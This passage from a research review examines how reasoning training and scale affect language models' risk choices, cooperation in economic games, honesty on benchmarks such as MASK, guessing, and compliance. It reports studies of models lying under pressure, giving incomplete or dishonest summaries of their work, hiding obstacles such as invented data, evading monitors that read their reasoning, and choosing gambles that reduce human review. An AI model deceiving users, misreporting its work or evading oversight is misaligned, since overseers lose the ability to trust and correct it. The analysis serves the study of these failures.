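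Ge and colleagues describe people's choices with prospect theory, a psychological model in which people weight amounts and probabilities unevenly. If $x$ is an amount of money as a fraction of 5,000 and $p$ is its probability, then

$$v(x) = x^{\sigma}, \qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

$$\Pr(\text{gamble}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[\,w(0.8)\,v(1)\; -\; v(0.7)\,]}}$$

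The parameter $\beta$ measures decisiveness. A person with $\beta = 0$ picks at random, and one with a high $\beta$ nearly always picks the option they value more. The best fit to the human choices between gains has $\sigma = 0.87$, $\gamma = 0.79$ and $\beta = 96$. With these values, the certain 3,500 is worth 0.733 and the gamble 0.727, which gives a 36% chance of gambling. For losses the fitted $\beta$ is 0.01, so the predicted choices are almost random.

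These parameters are only a rough description, because very different values can fit a model about equally well when it always makes the same choice on three gambles. GPT-5.1's fitted $\sigma$ is also 0.87, but the 95% interval for that number runs from 1.28 to 1.35 and does not contain it. The estimate therefore does not reliably show that GPT-5.1 differs from people mainly in decisiveness.

The correlations are better evidence. For every version of every question, Ge and colleagues calculated the share of responses that chose a given option, then correlated these shares between models, people and the payoff maximizer. The commercial reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated with the maximizer at 0.86 to 1, while the chat models were below 0.5. No commercial model correlated with people above 0.42, and the reasoning models correlated less with people than the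 chat models did. People's correlation with the maximizer was only 0.14, but the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from it.

Reasoning models gave almost the same answers whichever option came first and whether the amounts were gains or losses. Chat models were sensitive to both. People looked more like the reasoning models, which surprised the researchers. Part of the resemblance probably comes from the measure, which compares shares of choices between versions of a question. A group that splits near 50–50 every time will look very consistent, even if its members choose at random.

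The models also saw some gambles as lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, with no stated odds. In this format, all of them chose less like a maximizer and more like people. The shift was large for chat models and most of the open reasoning models, but small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Many reasoning models therefore behave like maximizers mostly when the prompt states the odds.

### What the open models isolate

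Three pairs of open models allow closer comparisons. The table gives each model's fitted decisiveness when the prompt states the odds. The fit caps decisiveness at 1,000.

| Pair | Chat model (gains / losses) | Reasoning model (gains / losses) | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 / 0.01 | 1,000 / 403 | Extra pretraining on mathematics, and post-training |
| Qwen3-30B | 56 / 0.01 | 726 / 1,000 | Post-training as a whole |
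| Olmo-3-7B | 215 / 121 | 1,000 / 1,000 | Post-training from a shared base |

In all three pairs, the reasoning model was much closer to the payoff maximizer. It was also slightly further from people in the two Qwen pairs but slightly closer in the Olmo pair. None of the pairs isolates outcome-based reinforcement learning.

The Olmo checkpoints come closer to doing so, and they point to an earlier stage. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model already had a decisiveness of 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses, and preference optimization and reinforcement learning changed its choices very little. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of either later stage and suggest that supervised fine-tuning causes the split. That explanation is slightly too simple, because when the same model was given past payoffs instead of odds, its decisiveness for gains was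 only 22 after fine-tuning and rose to 1,000 after preference optimization. That increase still came before any training that rewarded correct answers.

The Allen Institute began the chat model's fine-tuning from the reasoning model's fine-tuned checkpoint. That checkpoint already chose like a maximizer, and further fine-tuning on chat examples reduced its decisiveness to 309 for gains and 130 for losses. Chat training therefore caused at least part of the gap between the two Olmo models by moving the chat model away from maximizing. Reinforcement learning could still be indirectly responsible for the checkpoint's maximizing, since some of the reasoning examples came from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning.

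Larger open models were generally closer both to people and to the maximizer. This is weak evidence about scale, because the small and large Qwen models belong to different generations and only the Olmo reasoning model comes in two sizes with a similar recipe. Both Olmo sizes match the maximizer almost perfectly when the prompt states the odds, which leaves little room for the larger one to do better.

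### Newer models and the expected-value rule

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) looked for the same tendency across model generations in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. In their basic test, a model chooses between a guaranteed number of tokens (a made-up currency) and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. A risk-neutral model, which values a gamble at its average payoff, switches to the guaranteed amount between 9 and 10 tokens and scores 9.5. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. The researchers had turned off the models' built-in reasoning, so the trend doesn't depend on it. However, asking the early models to explain their thinking before answering brought them closer to neutral.

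Newer models are more risk-neutral than older ones, but not because they have learned to calculate expected values. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families on realistic scenarios in areas such as medicine, farming and pensions. Two other language models classified 13,538 responses that had chosen the option with the lower expected value. Most of the models, including older ones, had stated an expected value in at least 93% of these responses, and it was rarely wrong. The older models more often went on to reject the result because of details in the scenario. Among responses that chose the higher expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The researchers acknowledge that a written explanation may not be the real cause of a choice, but the choices themselves shifted in the same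 direction in six of the seven families.

There are exceptions. Four recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, became more cautious as the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly cautious with a teachers' pension fund. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen scenarios. In one of these, an AI system can either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. Claude Opus 5 chose the certain 14, saying that it didn't value independent decision-making for its own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol took the gamble even when the certain option was 34, because the gamble's average was 45. Maximizing expected value is harmless when the payoff is tokens, but in this scenario it means maximizing freedom from oversight.

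Claude Opus 5 is evidence that capable models don't have to become risk-neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues leave open which kind of training produced the trend toward risk neutrality in the other models, and we can't determine this by comparing model generations.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) made twelve models choose investments with a single token, so the models could not reason in writing first. All twelve were risk-averse. One choice was between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. This caution may be due more to the topic of investment than to the lack of reasoning. The options already stated the expected return, so a risk-neutral model could have picked the higher one without reasoning, and investment questions made even GPT-5.6 Sol cautious when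 it could explain itself.

Choices between gambles may also reveal little about a model's attitude to risk elsewhere. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models and kept the 29 that answered competently and consistently enough. Their survey asked how likely the model would be to take risks such as going skydiving or voicing an unpopular opinion at work. Survey scores predicted how risky a model's advice was when people described real dilemmas, such as whether to retrain for a new career, but choices between gambles did not. Among people, too, survey answers predicted which advice they preferred and choices between gambles did not.

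Fish and colleagues found that models often read small lotteries as maths problems and gave the "correct" answer. Prizes had to reach about $1,000 before the lotteries could distinguish between models that behaved very differently elsewhere. Two of the three lottery pairs that Ge and colleagues used had top prizes of 100 or less. Ge and colleagues' results are good evidence that reasoning models apply the expected-value rule to short numerical gambles, but weak evidence that such a model will tell someone to quit their job.

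### Public goods games

In a public goods game, each player does best by keeping their money, but the group does best if everyone contributes. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used groups of four in which each player has 100 points and either keeps them all or contributes them all. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally, so a player with $k$ contributors in the group earns

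$$\frac{2 \times 100\,k}{4} = 50k \ \text{ by contributing,} \qquad 100 + 50k \ \text{ by keeping.}$$

Here $k$ includes the player in the first case but not in the second. If everyone contributes, each player gets 200 points, and if nobody does, each gets 100. Whatever the others do, contributing lowers a player's own total by 50 points and raises each of the other three players' totals by 50. Li and Shirado tested four pairs of models on a single-round version of the game, with 100 trials each.

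| Without reasoning | Contributed | With reasoning | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Same model, extended thinking | 93% |

The two DeepSeek models share a base model, and the Claude comparison uses the same weights throughout. DeepSeek-V3's 23% shows that a chat model can also keep its points most of the time.

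Li and Shirado also added reasoning to GPT-4o without changing its weights. When they made it write 15 reasoning steps before choosing, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%, and five or six steps were enough to produce most of that drop. Written reasoning alone therefore accounts for 63 of the 76 percentage points between GPT-4o and o1, but it lowered Claude's rate by only 6 points. Asking GPT-4o to reconsider its first answer cut its rate by more than half. In one example, GPT-4o's last reasoning step was to ensure "self-interest", which was not in the instructions.

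Keeping the points reduced group earnings when the game was repeated. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932 points and groups of four o1 models earned 740. (These figures appear to be how much more each group earned than if every member had kept everything, with a maximum of 4,000.) In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but GPT-4o gradually stopped contributing and everyone ended up with less.

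*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game, in which seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Before each round, each copy chooses between one group whose members can pay to reward or punish one another and another whose members can't. It can then contribute up to 20 tokens. The game multiplies each group's contributions by 1.6 and divides the total equally among that group's members.

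People in an earlier experiment with this design contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 and the other chat models between 13.7 and 14.9. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 5.4, o1-preview 9.2 and o3-mini between 9.3 and 12.6. However, even the cooperative models differed from people in how they enforced cooperation. Every model used rewards more often than punishments, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded.

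These comparisons are between unrelated models, and the closest thing to a controlled test gave the opposite result. o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, so the rise is uncertain, but it doesn't fit the idea that more reasoning makes models more selfish. DeepSeek-V3 contributed 72% of its tokens here, against 23% in Li and Shirado's one-shot game, so the rules of the game also matter a great deal.

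### Replications in 2026

Larger, later studies suggest that the pattern is less general. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with the same conflict between self-interest and joint gain, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Across generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in OpenAI's small models but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models.

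In Affonso's study, reasoning made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, but its thinking version cooperated only 3% of the time. The gap may have been smaller in Affonso's study because even the chat models gave written reasons for many of their decisions; across all models, about two-thirds of decisions came with reasons. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%, which is some evidence that larger models cooperate more, but Anthropic may also train them differently.

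A model that cooperates less isn't necessarily less humanlike. Affonso cites an average human cooperation rate of about 37% in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. In Li and Shirado's version, GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time and o1 16%. The comparison is loose because the payoffs differ between experiments, but o1 was probably closer to people.

A chat model's high rate of cooperation may not reflect much understanding of the game. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) included a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other does, so selfish and generous players alike should always cooperate. The newer reasoning models almost always did, but Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o did not. The researchers point out that the two groups are a generation apart and differ in much besides reasoning.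 *The Memory Curse* (2026) likewise found cooperation less stable without explicit reasoning. In its public goods game, Llama-4-Scout always cooperated when shown no past rounds, but only about 70% of the time when shown 80.

### Changed values or a changed reading of the task

A reasoning model that keeps its points may be giving less weight to the other players, or it may be treating the prompt as an exercise with a correct answer. The second explanation is plausible because the points are worth nothing to the model and the prompt reads like a textbook problem. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, models whose cooperation collapsed often cited the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

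The harmony game can't separate these explanations, since a selfish player and a good student would both cooperate. The dictator game separates them better. A player has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has no points and no say. Giving nothing maximizes the player's own points.

In Li and Shirado's experiment, GPT-4o gave 49.6 points on average and o1 gave 42.0. o1 gave nothing in 16% of its responses. If it gave exactly half in all the others, the average would be 42.0 and the standard deviation 18.3, matching the reported figures. So o1 seems to have split the points evenly most of the time and occasionally solved for the maximum, as if it read the same prompt in two ways. DeepSeek-V3 gave 48.8 points on average, while DeepSeek-R1 gave 27.6 with a standard deviation of only 4.2. Consistently giving about 28 points doesn't solve any maximization problem, so it looks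 more like R1 gave less weight to its partner.

Two other results are evidence against the idea that reasoning models are only solving an exercise. o1 contributed somewhat more to the public good when the starting amounts were larger, although contributing loses half the stake whatever its size. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their game as a story, o1-mini still defected and Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated.

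A better test would change the instructions and keep the payoffs the same. For their survey, Fish and colleagues told models that the question was subjective and that there was "no right or wrong answer". Researchers could add the same statement to the public goods prompt without mentioning fairness or the other players, since mentioning them might make the model more generous. They could also ask the model which option earns it the most points, and then ask which option it chooses. The model can give the textbook answer to the first question, so it has less reason to repeat that answer as its choice.

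If these prompts closed the gap between a chat model and a reasoning model built on the same base, reasoning training would mainly have changed how the model interprets the task. If the reasoning model correctly reported which option was selfish and that nobody was asking for it, but still chose it more often than the chat model, a change in values would be the better explanation. Both models should also answer with and without written reasoning, since GPT-4o's drop from 96% to 33% happened without any training.

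A change in how a model reads a prompt could still matter in practice. An agent dividing a shared computing budget will probably get a prompt full of numbers, and nobody will tell it that there is no right answer.

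## Honesty

A model can mislead people in at least three ways. It can assert something it treats as false, guess when it doesn't know, or leave out what mattered when it describes its reasoning or work. Only the first is strictly dishonest, but all three give people a wrong idea of what the model knows or has done.

The three failures don't rise and fall together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September, reports that the model went along with requests to assert known falsehoods more often than recent Claude models. It also declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, but was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

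### Lying under pressure

The early evidence on scale comes from MASK, a benchmark Ren and colleagues published in March 2025. Each of its 1,500 scenarios concerns a checkable statement, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. To find out what a model believes, the researchers ask it three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no statements they add two related questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A separate prompt then gives the model a reason to say something else, such as a press statement or grant proposal that would look better with a false claim in it.

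A language model converts each response into a position on the statement, and a program compares the two positions. The tested model counts as lying if it contradicts its own belief, but not if it avoids taking a position or has no consistent belief. The honesty score is the share of scenarios without a lie. The automated labels matched the researchers' own labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied, its answers matched the labels 83.6% of the time.

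Across 27 models from five families, the computation used in training had a rank correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Ren and colleagues mostly claim only that larger models don't become more honest, which is wise because the −0.60 partly reflects how MASK counts lies. It counts a lie only when a model contradicts its own belief, and small models often have no belief to contradict. The full results for Qwen2.5, a family of chat models that differ mainly in size, show how much this matters. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

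| Parameters | Evaded or had no belief | Honest | Lied | Lies as a share of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 69% | 16% | 15% | 49% |
| 3 billion | 36% | 31% | 34% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 32% | 29% | 39% | 57% |
| 32 billion | 27% | 29% | 44% | 60% |
| 72 billion | 28% | 23% | 49% | 68% |

The share of scenarios with a lie more than triples from the smallest model to the largest, but most of that increase comes from the small models giving fewer definite answers. Among definite answers, the share of lies still rises from 49% to 68%. Lying doesn't always increase with size, however. In Llama 3.1, the share of scenarios with a lie rose from 23.5% at 8 billion parameters to 43.5% at 70 billion, then fell to 28.0% at 405 billion. Ren and colleagues also found that the correlation weakened when they left out cases without a belief, and disappeared when they also counted a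 model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts.

Differences in post-training are the other problem with a correlation across models. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.3 lied in 44.9% of scenarios, compared with 26.7% for the Llama 2 chat model of the same size. Llama 3.3 had more training computation, so the pair contributes to the trend, but Meta had also changed how it trained the model to behave. The results include no base models, so they can't show whether pretraining alone makes a model more willing to lie.

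Larger chat models may also lie more because they follow instructions better. A small model that loses track of a request to lie will look more honest than a large one that carries it out. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard run by the company that helped build the benchmark, reports that 15–25% of the prompts in most categories, and about half of the disinformation prompts, directly ask the model to take a position it believes is false.

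Ren and colleagues have some evidence that values are involved. Using the method from *Utility Engineering*, they estimated how much each model preferred honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less, with a correlation of about −0.52 or stronger, depending on how they treated missing beliefs. So forced choices between short descriptions of outcomes, despite their faults, predict behaviour to some extent.

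### Chat and reasoning versions

Scale Labs keeps 500 scenarios private and has scored several models with and without reasoning. The table gives their honesty scores with 95% margins. It also includes two versions of Grok 4.1 that xAI tested on the public scenarios (*Grok 4.1 Model Card*, 2025).

| Less reasoning | Score | More reasoning | Score | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.3 ± 3.3 | Same model, thinking | 82.1 ± 1.3 | Thinking |
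| o3-mini, low effort | 49.7 ± 3.2 | o3-mini, high effort | 46.8 ± 2.6 | Amount of thinking |
| Grok 4.1, non-thinking | 54 | Grok 4.1, thinking | 51 | Thinking, perhaps also training |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.1 ± 2.0 | Flash Thinking | 49.5 ± 0.8 | Training and thinking |
| GPT-4o | 60.1 ± 2.1 | o1 | 59.3 ± 1.3 | Training and thinking |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.5 ± 1.7 | DeepSeek-R1 | 57.3 ± 2.6 | Training and thinking |

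Claude and DeepSeek clearly lied less with reasoning. The other four differences are too small to distinguish from zero. This includes Grok's, because each of its rates has a standard error of about 1.6 points on 1,000 questions. If training on right answers generally made models more likely to lie, at least one of the last three rows should show an increase.

A higher score doesn't always mean more honesty, though. On the main MASK dataset, Qwen's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview lied in 25.2% of scenarios, compared with 43.9% for Qwen2.5-32B. But it also gave fewer explicitly honest answers (20.3% against 28.7%) and was less accurate, so it mostly just took a clear position less often. R1's improvement over V3 is more convincing because its honest answers also increased, from 20.8% to 24.7%. Even so, the improvement may come from the helpfulness and safety rewards in R1's training.

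OpenAI's models also allow a rough comparison with scale, because GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o mainly through better pretraining, and o1 mainly through reasoning training. On the private scenarios, GPT-4.5 scored 56.9, with a margin of 4.0, and GPT-4o scored 60.1, so better pretraining made no detectable difference, and neither did reasoning training.

### MASK results in 2026

Differences between developers are now much larger than any of these effects. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives Code World Model, a coding model, an honesty score of around 45%. Most of the models it was compared with scored similarly, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%. A third-party guide to an Anthropic system card, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, lists 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for the more capable Mythos Preview. These models are far more capable than those of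 early 2025, most of which lied in more than a third of scenarios.

The old trend still partly holds. The preview of an independent replication, *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, reports that most of seven newer models were about as honest as the trend predicted or less so. Two were substantially more honest than predicted and were also among the most accurate, which shows that a lot of training computation needn't produce a lot of lying. The replication's author points out that an estimate of training computation combines data, post-training and reinforcement learning, so these results can't show which part of training made the difference.

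Developers increasingly train for honesty directly. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), a language model judges how bad an undesirable behaviour is during training, and the reward falls accordingly. The reward in reinforcement learning therefore no longer depends on the outcome alone. The MASK benchmark had already become a target by then. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the company's condition for deployment, a lying rate on MASK below 50%. The thinking version of Grok 4.1 met it with a rate of 49%.

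In August, xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 reported lying rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. These rates can't be compared with the earlier figure of 49%, because xAI had changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. The change is reasonable, since playing a role isn't an attempt to deceive.

### Advice given before and after reasoning

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of thinking on honesty more directly. The researchers gave models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, your manager praises you for an analysis that a teammate produced, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise of anywhere from $1,000 to $100,000. The model has to say which option is better. In one condition, the researchers measured the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B" immediately after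 the question. In the other, they first had the model reason for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no set length.

Reading the probabilities directly avoids a weakness of comparisons with thinking mode on and off, because a model may keep reasoning in its visible answer when the mode is off. *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026) tests for this in Qwen3 and DeepSeek models.

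When forced to answer immediately, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often as the consequences of honesty got worse. Reasoning made them more likely to choose it, and longer reasoning generally strengthened the effect. This held for Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest with reasoning, but the size of its reasoning budget made little difference. In some cases the request to reason changed the answer before the model wrote anything, so part of the effect comes from the prompt rather than deliberation.

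People, unlike models, seem to become less honest when they have more time to think. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments by Capraro and others in which people playing a deception game were more honest under time pressure. Thinking would then make models both more honest and less humanlike. The comparison is loose, however, because the people were themselves deciding whether to deceive someone, while the models were giving advice.

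Advice on honesty is also weak evidence about a model's own honesty. In one dilemma, a babysitter has fed a chicken sandwich to a vegetarian couple's child, and the parents ask who ate the sandwich. Gemma 3 27B recommended that the babysitter claim to have eaten it, partly to keep the child out of trouble. The model advised a lie, but it gave its reasons openly and didn't deceive the person it was advising. Conversely, a model could recommend honesty to everyone and still misreport its own work.

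Most of these models are chat models, so the results concern the effect of thinking, not of reasoning training. Yuan and colleagues also tested the reasoning-trained versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3, setting the length of reasoning in tokens, and charted the results in an appendix. They draw no conclusion from those results, and their main claims rest on the other models. The most useful comparison for studying reasoning training would be between the forced answers of the chat and reasoning versions, since neither has written any reasoning at that point.

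### Are dishonest answers less stable?

Yuan and colleagues think reasoning makes models more honest because dishonest answers are less stable than honest ones. When they reworded a dilemma, sampled a new chain of reasoning or added noise to the model's activations, dishonest recommendations often became honest, while honest ones rarely changed. On their account, dishonest answers occupy small regions of the model's representation space, and a long chain of reasoning tends to move the model out of them.

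The resampling result doesn't support this as well as it seems to. Let $h$ be the share of all answers that are honest. Draw two answers to each dilemma, and let $x$ be the share of pairs in which the first is honest and the second isn't. The model draws both in the same way, so the opposite order is just as common. Honest first answers therefore flip at a rate of $x/h$ and dishonest ones at a rate of $x/(1-h)$, and the ratio between these rates is

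$$\frac{x/(1-h)}{x/h} = \frac{h}{1-h}$$

If 80% of a model's answers are honest, its dishonest answers will flip four times as often as its honest ones, regardless of the shape of its internal space. If 80% were dishonest, the honest answers would flip more often, and honesty would look fragile. The same arithmetic applies to rewording, provided the baseline wording isn't special.

This argument doesn't directly apply to the noise experiment, because only one of the two answers has noise added. But adding noise once before a forced answer mostly had no effect, and the researchers suggest that noise has to build up over many steps. It's also possible that noise during reasoning just produces a different chain of reasoning, in which case the experiment is another form of resampling.

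Two further, better tests suggest that dishonesty is less stable than honesty in some models, but not as a general rule. In the first, the researchers took equal numbers of cases in which reasoning had changed the answer from honest to dishonest and from dishonest to honest, and made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning. In Gemma 3 4B, runs of honest answers lasted longer than runs of dishonest ones. In the second, they blended the internal states from two chains of reasoning that had reached the same answer, and checked whether the answer stayed the same throughout the blend. In Olmo 3 7B, it did for all 294 honest pairs but only 146 of 294 dishonest pairs. Gemma 3 12B showed a smaller gap, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models showed none until the researchers added noise.

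Forced answers may also look less honest because they contain more mistakes. The models tended to favour whichever option came last, and reasoning reduced this tendency. If a model would choose honesty in 90% of dilemmas on reflection but picks the wrong letter one time in eight when rushed, it will look honest 80% of the time. Removing the errors alone would raise this to 90%. But if position is the only source of error, mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning increased honesty in nearly every setting whichever option came last.

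Under either explanation, reasoning makes a model more likely to follow its usual tendency, and these models happened to be mostly honest. The late o3 checkpoint reasoned before it broke its promises, so reasoning doesn't prevent dishonesty once training has made it the model's usual choice.

### Guessing

A confident guess misleads the user about what the model knows, though it isn't a lie, since the model doesn't treat it as false. Outcome-based reinforcement learning gives a clear reason to expect more of these guesses. Suppose a model attempts a question 16 times without knowing the answer. It guesses right once, guesses wrong nine times, and admits that it doesn't know six times. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, the lucky guess gets an advantage of about +3.87. The other fifteen attempts each get about −0.26, so training discourages the admissions as much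 as the wrong answers.

A developer can change this by subtracting a penalty $c$ for each wrong answer and giving 0 for an admission. If a guess is right with probability $p$, guessing then pays only when

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, any chance of success makes guessing worthwhile. With a penalty of 1, the model should be more than 50% sure to guess, and with a penalty of 3, more than 75% sure.

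The leading models of autumn 2026 all have reasoning training, yet they guess at very different rates. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't answer a question correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

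So reasoning training doesn't inevitably make a model guess. The models might differ because some developers penalised wrong answers and others didn't, but developers rarely publish enough about their rewards to check. The figures are weak evidence about the effects of scale or thinking, because the models come from different companies and ran at different effort settings.

A high rate also doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest gives about 12 wrong answers, the same number as a model that answers only 40 correctly and guesses wrong on 20% of the rest. Knowledge probably increases with scale, as MASK's accuracy results suggest, so larger models can mislead people less often even if they are no more likely to admit ignorance.

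Comparisons within a company show smaller changes. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave both more correct and more incorrect answers than Mythos 5. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. xAI reported rates of 0.98% for Grok 4.5 and 1.7% for Grok 4.6 on an internal test of unsupported claims. Size is unlikely to explain the difference, since both models belong to the same family of about 1.5 trillion parameters, but Grok 4.6 had both longer supplemental training and further reinforcement learning.

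### Incomplete accounts of reasoning and work

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that MASK classifies lies of omission as evasion rather than lying, although these can mislead a user just as badly. A model can therefore do well on MASK and still give a poor account of its own work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be an example. It scored 89.1% on MASK, but Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's system card, that 65.2% of its summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. The summary figures are second-hand, and the two models differ in capability as well as training, so the contrast doesn't isolate a cause, but it suggests that this kind of failure can become much rarer in more capable models.

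In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, which suggests that the models can report obstacles but don't always do so unprompted.

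Outcome rewards could plausibly contribute to these omissions. Suppose an agent can't find a data file, fills the gap with invented numbers and produces a chart that passes every test. A program that checks the chart gives the same reward whether or not the agent mentions the invented numbers. If a language model grades the final report instead, an agent that admits the problem may get a lower score. But OpenAI compared finished models, so its results can't show whether reinforcement learning, scale or something else caused the omissions. Testing checkpoints from one run on tasks with a missing file would give a direct answer, especially if one copy of the run rewarded agents for reporting the problem.

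A model's written reasoning can also leave out what decided its answer. Yuan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash chains of reasoning from Gemma 3 27B, cut off before the recommendation, and asked it to predict the recommendation. Gemini's predictions were correct about 97% of the time when the recommendation was honest, but only about 53% when it was dishonest. Many of the chains read like balanced lists of pros and cons, then unexpectedly ended with advice to deceive.

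Gemini predicted dishonesty from the reasoning in 53% of the dishonest cases and only 3% of the honest ones. Half of the sample was dishonest, so its overall accuracy was about 75%, and its predictions of dishonesty were almost always right. The paper's description of the 53% as no better than chance therefore understates how much the reasoning reveals, since it gave a usable warning in about half of the dishonest cases, though none in the rest. In a replication that used only the first 1,000 words of each chain of reasoning, which sometimes gave the decision away, the prediction was right for 70–81% of dishonest recommendations across three models.

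Gemma 3 27B is a chat model, so its gaps can't be due to dedicated reasoning training. Reasoning models may have different gaps. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its extended thinking, and took this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Being able to evade monitors isn't evidence that a model does so in ordinary use. But it makes written reasoning less useful for measuring honesty, because a model that leaves out its reasons for deceiving someone will look more honest than one that writes them down.

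## Compliance with harmful requests and with ordinary instructions

A model can be honest about what it is doing and still comply with a harmful request. It can also refuse every request it should but fail to follow an ordinary instruction, such as to answer without commas. Studies of open models have found both more compliance with harmful requests and less with ordinary instructions after reasoning training. The training therefore can't simply be making models more or less obedient, and a single "compliance" score would hide these opposite changes.

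### Harmful requests after training on right answers

Cho and colleagues' reweighting formula predicts that rewarding correct mathematics and code will not change a model's safety if safety is unrelated to success. They tested this by giving 1,418 prompts to Qwen2.5 models before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning. The prompts came from five sets covering hate speech, polarising topics, physical safety and more general misuse. One classifier scored each response from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful), and another labelled it as harmful or not.

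On average across six trained models, the score changed by −0.02 (95% interval: −0.040 to 0.006) and the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points. In two models fine-tuned to copy written reasoning, the score rose by 0.83 and the share of harmful responses rose by 24.8 percentage points.

The paper shows the differences by size, algorithm and task only in charts, but its full results are enough to calculate the change for each model. The changes below weight each of the five sets by its number of prompts, and the average of the first six rows matches the overall figures.

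| Starting model | Further training | Change in score | Change in harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | Reward, mathematics | +0.09 | +2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B chat | Reward, mathematics | +0.19 | +4.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | Reward, code | −0.21 | +0.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | Reward, mathematics | −0.06 | +2.6 points |
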